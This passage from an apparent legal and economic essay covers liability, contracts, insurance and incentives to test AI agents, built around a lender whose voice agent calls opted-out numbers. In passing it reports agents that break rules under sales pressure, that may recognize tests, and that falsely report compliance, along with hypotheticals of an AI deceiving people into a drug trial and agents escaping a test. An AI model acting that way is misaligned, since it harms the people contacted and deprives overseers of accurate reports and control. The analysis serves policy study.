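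The model for a compliance defense is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 2025. A large organization commits an offense if an employee, an agent or another associated person commits fraud to benefit the organization or its clients. It has a defense if it proves that its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none. Similar offenses cover bribery and helping others to evade tax.

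The British offense in section 199 requires a human or a company to have committed fraud, and an AI system is not a person who can be "associated" with anyone. Slabe's version requires harm instead of an underlying crime, so prosecutors would not have to fit an agent's behavior to the definition of a crime written for people. This solves the problem of the missing guilty mind, but it also makes the offense very wide, because agents can cause harm lawfully. A trading agent that causes a competitor's fund large losses by making better predictions has caused harm above almost any threshold. The statute would have to specify which kinds of harm count.

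The wording also affects who could be guilty. Slabe writes "developed and deployed", which fits OpenAI in July 2026 but not the lender, which only bought the agent. The vendor built the agent but doesn't use it in its own business, so the wording fits the vendor only if the statute defines deployment to include selling. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover both the lender and the vendor, but also every small shop with a chatbot. Section 199 avoids that by covering only large organizations.

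American courts might object to the burden of proof. Slabe describes the proposal as "in substance" a negligence offense in which the defendant has to prove that it took care. The Supreme Court lets legislatures make defendants prove a separate defense, but prosecutors must prove every element of the crime itself beyond a reasonable doubt. A defendant would quote Slabe's description to argue that negligence is really an element. Congress could probably word the statute to avoid this problem, and the Court has been fairly tolerant of such wording.

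Slabe is too optimistic in predicting that a responsible AI company "would have little to worry about", because a jury would judge the precautions after serious harm had occurred, and there is no settled standard for testing agents. A British case gives some reason for concern. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery. The company had reported the bribes to the police itself and argued that its general policies on honesty and its payment controls were adequate for a firm of about 30 people.

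Even so, Slabe's offense has an advantage over current US law because it would make the company's safeguards the subject of the trial. Under respondeat superior, a company's guilt depends on whether an employee had a guilty mind, however good or bad its safeguards were. The SEC's market access rule also targets safeguards, but it lets the agency act on bad controls before anyone is harmed and without a conviction. That is probably the better model for everyday violations such as the lender's calls. A criminal offense makes more sense for harm on the scale of an attack on a hospital, where a fine of a few million dollars would seem too small.

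### What an adequate program for an agent would contain

No authority has approved a model program for AI agents. When the Department of Justice (2026) announced Blanche's memorandum, Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the AI task force, said companies should limit what an agent is authorized to do, monitor its effects in real time, and welcome independent testing. Together with the older standards and the 2026 experiments, these recommendations show fairly concretely what the lender would need.

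The lender's compliance program should start with a block outside the model that stops the agent from dialing any number on the opt-out list. The lender should also put the opt-out rule in the agent's instructions, because agents broke rules far more often when they had to find them in a document. Permissions and instructions don't by themselves prove that the program works, so someone has to try to get past the block and record the result.

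The lender should then test the agent under realistic working conditions, with the real sales target, a deadline, and a manager who presses for results. The customers should be invented but realistic enough that the model doesn't easily recognize a test. The lender should set the acceptable failure rate in advance and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model, since newer models sometimes break more rules than older ones. If the vendor won't announce such changes, the lender can't run an adequate program.

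Software can compare the call log with the opt-out list every few minutes, but a person has to read its alerts. Knight's 97 emails were useless because no one had the job of reading them. The alerts should go to a named employee who can stop the campaign without asking the sales department and whose bonus doesn't depend on loan sales. The agent's own reports are no substitute for this monitoring, because many reports in the experiments falsely claimed compliance.

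The lender also needs to keep enough of the log to reconstruct each call, including the instructions, the model version and any warnings from staff. It should assign someone beforehand to preserve the evidence and consider reporting if something goes wrong, because both the charging policy and the sentencing credit depend on how quickly it acts.

A small lender can't do all of this at the scale of a large bank, and US prosecutors and courts take a company's size into account. But the opt-out block and the automatic comparison are cheap, and a program without them would be hard to defend. The more a lender leaves to the agent, the more it needs the expensive measures. An agent that reads out a fixed offer needs little beyond the opt-out block. If the agent negotiates rates and explains fees, it could mislead customers even when the block works, so someone has to check what it tells them.

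## Can the fine be passed on by contract or insurance?

If the lender's compliance program fails and it has to pay, it can seek reimbursement under a contract or an insurance policy, within legal limits. A contract between two companies can't change which of them is liable to the authorities or to the people the lender called.

Without a contract, the lender has little legal basis for passing on the fine. US federal courts seldom let one wrongdoer recover a share from another unless a statute provides for it, and the Supreme Court refused to create such a right for antitrust damages in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). The GDPR lets a company that has fully compensated the victims recover the other responsible companies' shares, but this right covers only compensation, not fines.

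### What the contracts say

Vapi sells a platform for building voice agents, so its position is close to the vendor's in the running example. Under Vapi's *Terms of Service* (2026), whatever an agent does counts as done on the customer's behalf. The customer must also cover Vapi's losses if the customer breaks telemarketing law, expressly including the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Under such a contract, if the people called sued both the lender and the vendor, the lender would have to cover the vendor's losses. The *Terms of Service* of LiveKit, a competing platform, likewise makes the customer responsible for configuring prompts and guardrails.

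The developers' terms are similar. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a human should review them first. The agents section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tells customers "You are responsible for actions they take" and requires them to set limits and review what the agents do.

The table compares the main clauses. The last column describes the general business agreement that OpenAI used from May 2025 and has since replaced. The version dated January 1, 2026 keeps the 12-month cap, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

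| Clause | Vapi | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | The customer may not use the service unlawfully | Each side obeys the laws that apply to it | The customer may not use the service unlawfully |
| Outside claims that the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outside claims that the customer covers | Almost any claim arising from its use | Claims about its data or about forbidden uses | Claims about its content, its applications or forbidden uses |
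| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees, or $100 if that is more | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Exceptions to the cap | None listed | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct |

None of these suppliers offers an indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses) for a customer's fine or the damages it owes for unlawful calls. The liability cap in Vapi's terms protects "each party" and has no exception for indemnities. Read literally, it also limits what a customer owes Vapi for telemarketing claims, though Vapi would surely dispute that reading.

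Caps like these are common. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI contracts with ordinary online software contracts, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout. Among AI vendors, 88% cap their own liability, compared with 81% of software vendors generally. Only 38% cap the customer's liability. 17% promise to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of software vendors. A vendor that makes no such promise must still obey the law, but its customer can't sue it for breach of contract if it doesn't. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, so small differences may mean little.

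### Why the lender would recover 6% at most

Suppose the lender pays its vendor $300,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The lender owes $5 million for the calls, so it can recover at most 6% from the vendor. If a manager read the log and let the calls continue, the lender could owe $15 million and recover at most 2%.

The lender might well recover nothing from the vendor on terms like Vapi's. It first has to show that the vendor broke a promise, which is hard when the vendor supplies the service "as is". A promise in a signed order form that the agent will check for opt-outs would solve this problem, because Vapi's order forms override its general terms. The vendor would then argue that the damages the lender owes to third parties are an indirect loss, which the contract excludes altogether.

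Vapi also accepts no liability for problems caused by language models that its customers choose to connect from outside developers. If such a model made the agent ignore opt-outs, the lender would have to seek compensation from the developer. But a lender that connected the model through its own account has agreed to the developer's liability cap, and one whose vendor supplied the model usually has no contract with the developer.

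A large bank can negotiate better terms than a small lender that accepts the vendor's standard contract. It could ask for a separate, higher cap on claims about unlawful calls. These terms seem far from settled, since Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists accuracy warranties and liability for AI hallucinations as "still under contention". A higher cap is worth only as much as the vendor can pay. If a start-up promises to cover $15 million but has only $1 million, it has not taken on much of the risk.

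### Where the law limits the shift

California law voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that the person knows is unlawful when doing it. That law governs Vapi's terms and Anthropic's terms for American customers. So if the vendor had promised to cover the lender's telemarketing claims, the promise would probably hold for calls that nobody at the lender knew about, but not for calls that a manager knowingly allowed.

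The law also limits the vendor's cap on damages. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract but not for willful injury. A vendor can therefore rely on its cap if its product malfunctions, but might lose it if it deliberately removed the opt-out block to make more calls and the lender could prove a wrong beyond breach of contract.

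Whether an insurer may pay depends on the state. An Illinois real estate agency settled a claim over 3,478 unsolicited faxes, which the telephone statute also covers, for $500 each. In *Standard Mutual Insurance v. Lay* (2013), the Illinois Supreme Court held that public policy did not bar insurance for the $500 because it was not a punishment. Dish Network, under Colorado law, wanted its insurer to pay for the government's telemarketing suit. In 2018, the federal appeals court in Denver held that the statutory damages in that suit were penalties, which Colorado does not let companies insure. A lender could therefore insure the basic $5 million in Illinois but not in Colorado.

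The extra $10 million for willful or knowing calls would be harder to insure, since many states forbid insurance for punitive damages or willful wrongdoing. The rules can be even stricter for government penalties. California prohibits insurance for penalties in unfair competition suits brought by its attorney general, so OpenAI probably can't insure the penalties the state is seeking over the Hugging Face attack.

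Whether a company can insure against a GDPR fine depends on the country. *The Price of Data Security*, a 2018 guide by the law firm DLA Piper and the insurance broker Aon, classed these fines as insurable in only two of 30 European countries, Finland and Norway. It classed them as uninsurable in most of the others and as unclear in the rest. Legal costs and compensation are usually easier to insure, so a European lender may have useful cover even where it can't insure the fine.

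### Recovering the fine from a manager

A company could also try to recover its fine from the director who caused it. A German case will decide whether EU law allows this for cartel fines. Kinstellar recounts that companies in one group took part in a price-fixing cartel from 2002 to 2015. The German competition authority fined one of them 4.1 million euros and its managing director 126,000 euros. The company then sued the director for the 4.1 million.

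According to CMS, the lower courts refused to make him repay the fine or the costs of the investigation and defense. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, saw no bar to recovery in German law, but in *Beschluss KZR 74/23* (2025) it asked the CJEU whether Article 101 prevents a company from recovering the fine in this way.

The objection is that a company that gets its money back has less reason to obey the law. Gleiss Lutz notes that the CJEU has recognized a similar danger in letting companies deduct fines from their taxes. Few directors could pay 4.1 million euros themselves, so the money would often come from the insurance that companies buy for their managers, as FGvW points out. On the other hand, directors who risk personal ruin have a strong reason to prevent violations. That reason is much weaker if an insurer pays, although German policies usually exclude knowing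 breaches of duty.

The CJEU does not seem to have ruled in the cartel case yet. Bird & Bird expects the outcome to matter for GDPR fines too, according to its *Liability of board members and managing directors for corporate fines*. Heuking's *Recourse against managing directors for fines* (2026) reports that a Frankfurt appeals court held board members personally liable in October 2025 for fines under capital market law. If recovery is possible, a German lender could sue a managing director who launched the voice agent without any check for opt-outs. The lender would have to prove that the director neglected a duty, and the unforeseeable failure of a tested opt-out block would not prove that.

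### What insurers cover

Even where the law permits insurance, the lender's general business liability policy probably doesn't cover claims over the calls. The standard US policy has excluded claims under the telephone statute for about two decades, whether a human or a machine placed the calls. Insurers added the exclusion after a wave of suits over unsolicited faxes.

Insurers have since begun to exclude AI as well. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. These would apply to a voice agent, because it generates speech. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors, which applies to any claim based on the use, deployment or development of AI. If a company sued a manager over the agent, a policy with this exclusion might pay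 nothing.

Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI, and they tend to examine the system first. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, started offering insurance through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system beforehand to establish its expected performance. This insurance could help a lender whose agent respected opt-outs during the assessment but stopped doing so after an update. It might not help if the agent had always ignored them, because its performance would not have declined. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has published a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and ties insurance to an audit against that standard, including technical tests.

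### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurance that depends on testing could make companies more careful, even though being insured gives them less reason to be, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out when insurers can more than offset this problem. They can charge riskier customers more, make customers bear part of each loss, monitor them, and refuse to insure anyone who lacks certain safeguards. Trout works for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

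The argument is strongest when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a small lender has assets of $2 million, and its agent has a 10% chance of causing a $5 million liability. Monitoring every call would cost $250,000 and reduce the chance to 1%. The table gives the lender's expected cost for each choice, assuming the insurer covers the full $5 million and charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

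| | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Monitoring | $270,000 | $300,000 |

Without insurance, the lender can lose only its $2 million, so it saves money by not monitoring. With insurance, it saves money by monitoring, which cuts the premium from $500,000 to $50,000. But the cheapest option is neither insurance nor monitoring, so the lender won't buy insurance voluntarily. Insurance therefore gives the lender a reason to monitor only if a law, or a business partner such as a bank, requires it to be insured.

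It also depends on the insurer knowing whether the lender monitors the calls. An insurer that charges everyone the same premium removes the incentive and leaves only the moral hazard. Trout cites critics who have found that some insurers underpriced risks to win market share, accepted box-checking in place of real precautions, or encouraged customers to hide information. An insurer of AI agents could fail in the same way by accepting a certificate without checking how the agent behaves in use.

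Trout expects insurers to help least with small risks and with products that harm their own buyers, because market pressure already encourages care there. The lender's calls are a small risk by this standard, but someone who gets one unwanted call may not care enough to use a different lender, so market pressure on the lender is probably weaker than Trout assumes in the general argument.

Trout recommends that developers of the most capable models be required to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialized insurer that they own together. An insurer owned by only one developer would not meet the requirement, because that developer would still bear the risk. A single insurer would not need to skip inspections to undercut competitors, but it would also have less reason to keep its prices down. Trout doubts that such an insurer would emerge without a legal mandate.

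Vendors' updates are a problem for insurers too. Vapi reserves the right to update its platform "with or without notifying" customers, and if an update makes every customer's agent ignore opt-outs, insurers will receive all the claims at once. An insurer could require notice of each update and a new test before continuing cover, but a lender on standard terms can't promise to report updates that its vendor doesn't tell it about.

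## What does each rule do to the incentive to test before deployment?

An insurer or a business partner can insist on a test before launch, but most companies decide for themselves. A company that cares only about money will test whenever testing lowers the total it expects to spend on tests, repairs and penalties. Liability rules change that total, and some make it cheaper not to find out what an agent does.

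### Care under strict liability and negligence

Economists usually start from a model that Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School sets out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). A company spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident is then *p(x)*, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes the total:

*x + p(x)h*

Suppose the lender's campaign does $5 million of harm if it goes wrong, and the chance of this without precautions is 10%. The expected harm is $500,000. A block on opted-out numbers costs $50,000 and cuts the chance to 1%, which brings the total of precautions and expected harm down to $100,000. Also paying staff to listen to the calls would cost another $100,000 and cut the chance only to 0.5%, for a total of $175,000. So the lender should install the block but not pay staff to listen.

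Both liability rules lead the lender to install the block. Under strict liability, the lender pays for all the harm, so its own costs equal the total costs. Under negligence, a court asks whether the lender took the best level of care, and the lender installs the block because doing so frees it from liability.

The lender runs more campaigns under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a campaign costs it only the $50,000 for the block, because other people bear the remaining $50,000 of expected harm. It will therefore run a campaign that earns $70,000, even though the full cost is $100,000. Under strict liability, the lender bears the full cost, so it won't run that campaign. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced this distinction between how carefully a company does something and how often.

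Negligence also requires more of the courts, which have to determine both the best level of care and what the company did. If a court can't observe a precaution, it can't include it in the standard, and the company has no legal reason to take it. This is a problem for testing because a court can see that a lender made a thousand trial calls, but may not be able to tell whether the invented customers were realistic enough for the model to treat them as real.

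Testing prevents no harm until someone acts on the result. Shavell analyzed the incentive to learn about a risk in 1992, partly in work with Louis Kaplow. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes the results: strict liability gives a company the right incentive to find out, while the effect of negligence depends on exactly how the courts define it. The paper's own model adds insurance, which can leave a company worse off for having the information. A company that doesn't know how dangerous its agent is can insure at an average price. If it tests, it may learn that it faces a higher premium or expensive precautions.

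The earlier results also assume that a test doesn't change what the company pays for a given accident. In practice, a test produces a report, and plaintiffs who obtain it may be able to prove and claim more.

### How looking can raise the bill

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) addresses this problem for crimes by employees, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) illustrates it with an example. If a company doesn't monitor its staff, five of them break the law and the government detects one violation in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the government detects half of the violations, partly from the company's own records. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. It is better off not monitoring, and raising the fine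 doesn't help, because the expected fines rise by the same proportion in both cases.

The problem disappears if a company that monitors properly owes nothing. But then courts have to know what proper monitoring is, and companies no longer pay for all the harm a risky business causes. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a "composite regime", in which the penalty is high but companies that monitor and report pay a smaller one. The reduced penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. Arlen still seems to hold a similar view, since Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* describes her as opposing a full compliance defense but supporting deferred and non-prosecution agreements.

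Arlen and Kraakman also distinguish measures that prevent violations, such as locking a warehouse, from measures that make punishment more likely, such as recording phone calls. They favor strict liability to encourage prevention, because a company knows its own business better than a court does. To encourage detection, they favor a legal duty. Testing an AI agent does both, because it leads to repairs that prevent violations and leaves a record that helps to prove them.

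Their example doesn't fully apply to AI agents. Employees behave better under monitoring because they fear being caught, and Kolt doubts that monitoring and penalties will work on AI agents in the same way. The benefit of testing an agent has to come from repairing it. A repair can be more effective than disciplining one employee, because it applies to every call the agent makes afterwards, but it can also fail.

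### A worked case

This example uses invented figures to show how much the incentive to test depends on the legal rule. A lender is about to launch an agent that has a flaw with probability 0.2. A flawed agent causes a violation with probability 0.3, and the lender then pays a $10 million penalty. A test costs $0.2 million and finds 80% of flaws. A fix costs $0.5 million and fails 10% of the time. Withdrawing the agent costs $2 million.

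If the lender doesn't test, it expects to pay 0.2 × 0.3 × $10 million = $0.6 million. If it tests, it finds a flaw with probability 0.16 and misses one with probability 0.04. Missed flaws cost it 0.04 × 0.3 × $10 million = $0.12 million on average. Its total expected cost if it tests is therefore $0.2 million for the test, plus $0.12 million for missed flaws, plus 0.16 times the cost of the cheapest response to a flaw it finds.

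| Rule | Cheapest response to a found flaw | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Does the lender test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The law ignores what the lender knew | Fix, $0.8 million | $0.448 million | $0.60 million | Yes |
| B. A known flaw that recurs brings a higher penalty | Withdraw, $2 million | $0.64 million | $0.60 million | No |
| C. As B, but not testing also brings the higher penalty | Withdraw, $2 million | $0.64 million | $1.80 million | Yes |
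| D. The law exempts flaws the lender found and fixed | Fix, $0.5 million | $0.40 million | $0.60 million | Yes |

Under rule A, launching with a known flaw would cost 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million. Fixing it costs $0.5 million plus a 10% chance of the same $3 million, or $0.8 million, so the lender fixes it. Testing then costs $0.2 million + $0.12 million + 0.16 × $0.8 million = $0.448 million. The lender would stop testing if the test cost more than $0.352 million, if fewer than about 11% of agents had the flaw, or if the chance of a penalty fell below about 19%. The rule therefore encourages testing only if enforcement is reasonably active.

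Under rule B, a lender that knew of the flaw has a 0.9 probability of a $30 million penalty if the flaw recurs, because the test report makes the case easier to prove. The expected cost of a fix rises to $0.5 million + 0.1 × 0.9 × $30 million = $3.2 million, so withdrawing the agent is cheaper. The expected cost of testing is then $0.2 million + $0.12 million + 0.16 × $2 million = $0.64 million, slightly more than not testing. The lender therefore doesn't test, and the flaw stays in 20% of agents, compared with 5.6% under rule A.

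The lender avoids testing only if both the penalty and the probability rise. If only one rose, a fix would cost $1.4 million and testing $0.544 million, and the lender would test. It would also test under rule B if withdrawal cost less than $1.75 million, if fewer than about 5% of fixes failed, or if more than a quarter of agents had the flaw. So the companies that avoid testing are those with moderately risky agents that are hard to repair and expensive to give up. The US telephone statute likewise allows triple damages for knowing violations.

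Under Rule C, the lender no longer gains by not testing. An untested agent now costs it 0.2 × 0.3 × $30 million = $1.80 million, and even a 4% chance of having to pay the higher penalty for not testing would make testing cheaper. But if a court accepts a token test that costs $10,000 and finds nothing, the lender's total is $0.61 million, less than the $0.64 million for a real test. Rule C also leads a lender that finds a flaw to withdraw the agent, even though a fix would work nine times out of ten.

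A composite regime like Arlen and Kraakman's avoids both problems. Suppose the penalty is $30 million for a lender that didn't test and $10 million for one that tested and made a proper repair. A real test then costs $0.448 million, or $0.544 million if the report raises the chance of punishment to 0.9. Both are less than the $0.61 million a token test costs, and the lender fixes the flaw instead of abandoning the agent.

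Rule D is the cheapest for the lender because a failed fix brings no penalty. The total cost is $0.2 million + $0.12 million + 0.16 × $0.5 million = $0.40 million. The lender would stop testing if a test cost more than $0.40 million or a fix more than $1.75 million. It would also stop if it thought there was more than about a 46% chance that the authority would refuse the exemption and treat a failed fix as in rule B. The drawback is that the lender no longer cares how well the fix works. It would prefer a $0.1 million fix that fails half the time, which it would never choose under rule A. The Texas defense for violations found by testing is a narrow version of rule D, while the EU's sandboxes protect the trial but not the launch.

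The incentive can be weaker still under criminal law. Thomas, in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, argues that US law lets companies escape liability when no single employee committed the whole crime, and that algorithms will make this more common. Suppose software does something that is a crime only if a person knew about it. A test costs $0.2 million and may give an employee that knowledge, so the company's only legal reason to test is the risk that a court will treat its ignorance as willful.

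### Test reports as evidence

The jump from 0.3 to 0.9 in the worked case depends on the other side getting the report, which is fairly easy in the United States. Arlen and Kraakman point out that prosecutors can subpoena a company's records, and that neither the company nor its managers can withhold them by claiming the right against self-incrimination. In the Princeton Newport case, which they cite, prosecutors used the investment firm's own trading records and taped phone calls as evidence. In civil suits, plaintiffs can demand relevant documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

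Companies sometimes try to keep test results confidential by having lawyers commission the tests. US law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and material prepared for expected litigation. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and a routine check before launch is usually neither legal advice nor preparation for a lawsuit. This approach can also keep the results from the engineers who need them.

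A legislature could instead lower the penalty to offset the better evidence. If a test report triples the chance of punishment, a penalty of $3.33 million leaves the expected cost of an unrepaired flaw at $3 million, and the lender behaves as it does under rule A. Arlen and Kraakman discuss such adjustments. But a court would have to estimate how likely punishment would have been without the report, which nobody can observe.

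### The self-test privilege in US lending

Congress dealt with the same problem in lending in 1996 by giving lenders a privilege for tests of whether they discriminate, under both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act (Federal Reserve Board, 1997). Under the credit act's rules, government agencies and rejected applicants may not obtain or use a privileged test report to prove a violation of that act (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*).

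The conditions are strict:

- The test must be voluntary, so one that a US regulator or court orders doesn't count.
- The lender must have designed it specifically to check compliance with the credit act.
- It must produce new information that the lender couldn't have taken from its loan files. The standard example is sending in fictitious applicants.
- If the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must correct the cause and compensate any real applicant whom the test identified as a victim.

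These conditions suit a test before launch well. Suppose the lender's agent will also decide who gets a loan. The lender could give it pairs of invented applicants who differ only in race or sex and compare the decisions. No real customer has used the agent yet, so this information exists nowhere else. After launch, the easiest check would be to search the agent's records of real applications, but the privilege doesn't cover that. The commentary doesn't clearly settle whether the privilege covers running old applications through the new agent.

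The privilege would not protect a test of whether the agent respects opt-outs, because a different law governs those. It also does not apply in a suit brought only under a state's fair lending law. Even when the privilege applies, the lender may have to disclose that it ran a test, and when and how, so a plaintiff who learns that the lender changed the agent a week later can draw conclusions about what the test found. Once a court has found a violation, or the lender has admitted one, the report can help determine the penalty.

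A lender also loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself or voluntarily shows them to an agency. It therefore has to choose between keeping a test secret and using it as evidence of good conduct. The choice is easy when the result is good, but a lender that found a flaw and repaired it well may want to do both. The privilege covers tests that a lender conducts or authorizes, so it may not protect a vendor that tests its product before it has any customers.

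In the worked case, the privilege moves the lender from rule B back toward rule A. The lender still pays for its violations, but the test doesn't make them easier to prove. Victims lose evidence, though this matters less if lenders would not have tested without the privilege. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had a comparable privilege for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman considered those laws flawed because they didn't give companies proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

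### Companies that cannot pay

None of these rules gives a company with little to lose much incentive to test. If the lender has only $1 million, an untested agent costs it at most 0.2 × 0.3 × $1 million = $60,000 on average, which is less than the price of the test. Tripling the penalty doesn't change this, because the lender can't lose more than it has. Even under rule A, the lender needs roughly $6.5 million at stake before the test pays for itself.

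Forcing such a lender to test is not enough either. If it found a flaw, launching anyway would cost it 0.3 × $1 million = $300,000 on average, while a fix would cost $500,000. The law would also have to require the fix or forbid the launch. Arlen and Kraakman accept that specific duties may work better than strict liability when a company might be insolvent. An authority can also enforce a duty before anyone is harmed, when a much smaller penalty is enough. In this example, the lender would test if it were certain to be fined $300,000 for launching without a test.

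### Deployer, vendor, developer or all three

So far the lender has been the only company that could test. The table shows what is likely to happen if the law places liability elsewhere.

| Who is liable | Who tests | What goes untested | Who has a reason to hide results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Larger deployers, each on its own setup | Default prompts and model changes that the deployer can't see | The vendor from its customers, and the deployer from plaintiffs |
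| Vendor | The vendor, once for all customers | Each customer's documents, sales targets and staff | The vendor |
| Developer | The developer, on the model alone | The vendor's product and the customer's workplace | The developer |
| All three, sharing one penalty | Possibly nobody | Possibly everything | Each company from the other two |
| All three, each with its own duty to test | Each company, for the part it controls | Problems that arise only when the parts are combined | Any company whose penalty rises if it knew |

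The main argument for putting liability on the vendor is that testing would cost less. If 100 lenders use the same agent and each tests it separately, the tests cost $20 million in total. One test by the vendor costs $0.2 million, or $2,000 per lender. At that price, even rule B no longer discourages testing, since the expected cost per lender falls to $0.442 million.

But a vendor can't reproduce every customer's workplace, and an agent that follows a rule as the vendor words it may not follow it as a customer does. In the toner experiment, Okamoto and colleagues found that when the prompt mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied in every trial if the rule was a command but in only 40% if it was a neutral statement. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 100% to 60%, while Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. A vendor that tested only with its own carefully worded command would have found nothing wrong with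 any of the three. Changing the item the agent had to buy made little difference, though, so a vendor can probably save money by varying the products less and the wording and pressure more.

Suppose half of the flaws in the worked case come from the customer's documents and staff. The vendor's test then finds only 8 of every 20 flawed agents. If customers drop those 8, the share of agents that are flawed falls from 20% to about 13%. Under rule A, that is still just high enough to make a lender's own test worthwhile, but under rule B it is far too low. A vendor's test can therefore make customers less careful, especially if they mistake it for proof that the agent will work in their business.

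Liability for the deployer alone has the opposite weakness. In theory, customers would demand a tested product and make the vendor pay for failures, but contracts often cap the vendor's liability at one year's fees. With a cap of $300,000 per customer, the vendor would need at least 22 customers before a test paid for itself, even if every harmed customer could recover the full amount. A vendor might still test to protect its reputation. But if it finds a problem it can't fix, it loses sales by telling customers, and some customers may prefer not to know, because knowledge of the problem would raise their own penalty.

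If only the developer is liable, it will test the model thoroughly, but it can't see most of the conditions that make an agent break a particular rule, so it may restrict the model for everyone. The lender would lose its reason to put the opt-out rule in the agent's instructions, since the developer would pay for any calls that broke it.

Splitting one penalty among all three companies can be the worst rule for encouraging testing. If each pays a third of the $10 million, an untested agent has an expected cost of $0.2 million per company. A company that tested alone would expect to pay $0.336 million, so each waits for the others to test. Yet a single test would save the three companies an expected $0.152 million in total. They could agree to share the cost, but not if the developer has never heard of the lender.

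Separate duties avoid this because no company can rely on another's test. The developer would check how the model handles conflicts between goals and rules, the vendor would check the finished product, and the lender would check its own setup. These tests would still miss some problems that appear only when everything runs together, so the lender should test the complete system. Each company would also have to pass on its findings, or the next one would repeat the work.

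### Weil's case for strict developer liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) argues for making developers strictly liable, though for much larger risks than those of sales calls. He says that the developers of the most capable models impose risks on everyone else without paying for them. A negligence rule requires them only to follow established safety practices, while strict liability would also give them a reason to invent better ones. That matters because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Strict liability would also mean courts don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a very technical field.

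The largest harms would bankrupt the developer, so no court could collect the damages. Weil proposes charging the developer for the risk of such harms when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's main example, an AI system deceives or coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

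US courts would not award this today, because they generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. Here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Weil would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer unable to convince an insurer or its investors could not deploy the model.

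The proposal could recreate the problem that Arlen identified. The jury needs an estimate of the catastrophic risk, and the developer's own safety research would often be the best source. A developer could avoid producing the plaintiffs' main evidence by never measuring the risk, and could then dispute every estimate. Avoiding tests might not always help the developer, since a jury with no reliable figures could assume the worst. A court could also weaken the incentive to avoid testing by lowering the award for a developer that had tested properly and published the results.

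Weil acknowledges that developers might work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes basing the award partly on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger. This is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that experts can't yet measure.

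Another obstacle to Weil's argument is that US courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI to such activities. The comparison is weaker for an agent that sells loans, which is neither especially dangerous nor, by now, unusual. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. This objection follows from the earlier distinction between care and activity, because people can do too much of a common activity as well as a rare one.

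*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) rejects strict liability for AI harms across the board, but concedes that it is tempting because it is hard to say how a self-driving car was negligent or to prove that a neural network is defective. Another common objection is that liability discourages innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize useful research directly. That reply assumes courts will measure the risks fairly accurately. If courts overestimate the risks, useful projects will stop too.

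Weil's argument is strongest for harms that arise from the model itself and that no customer could prevent, such as agents breaking out of a developer's own test. It is much weaker for the lender's 10,000 calls, which the lender could have prevented with a $50,000 block. A rule that made the developer liable instead would remove the lender's reason to buy the block.

### Has any rule changed how much companies test?

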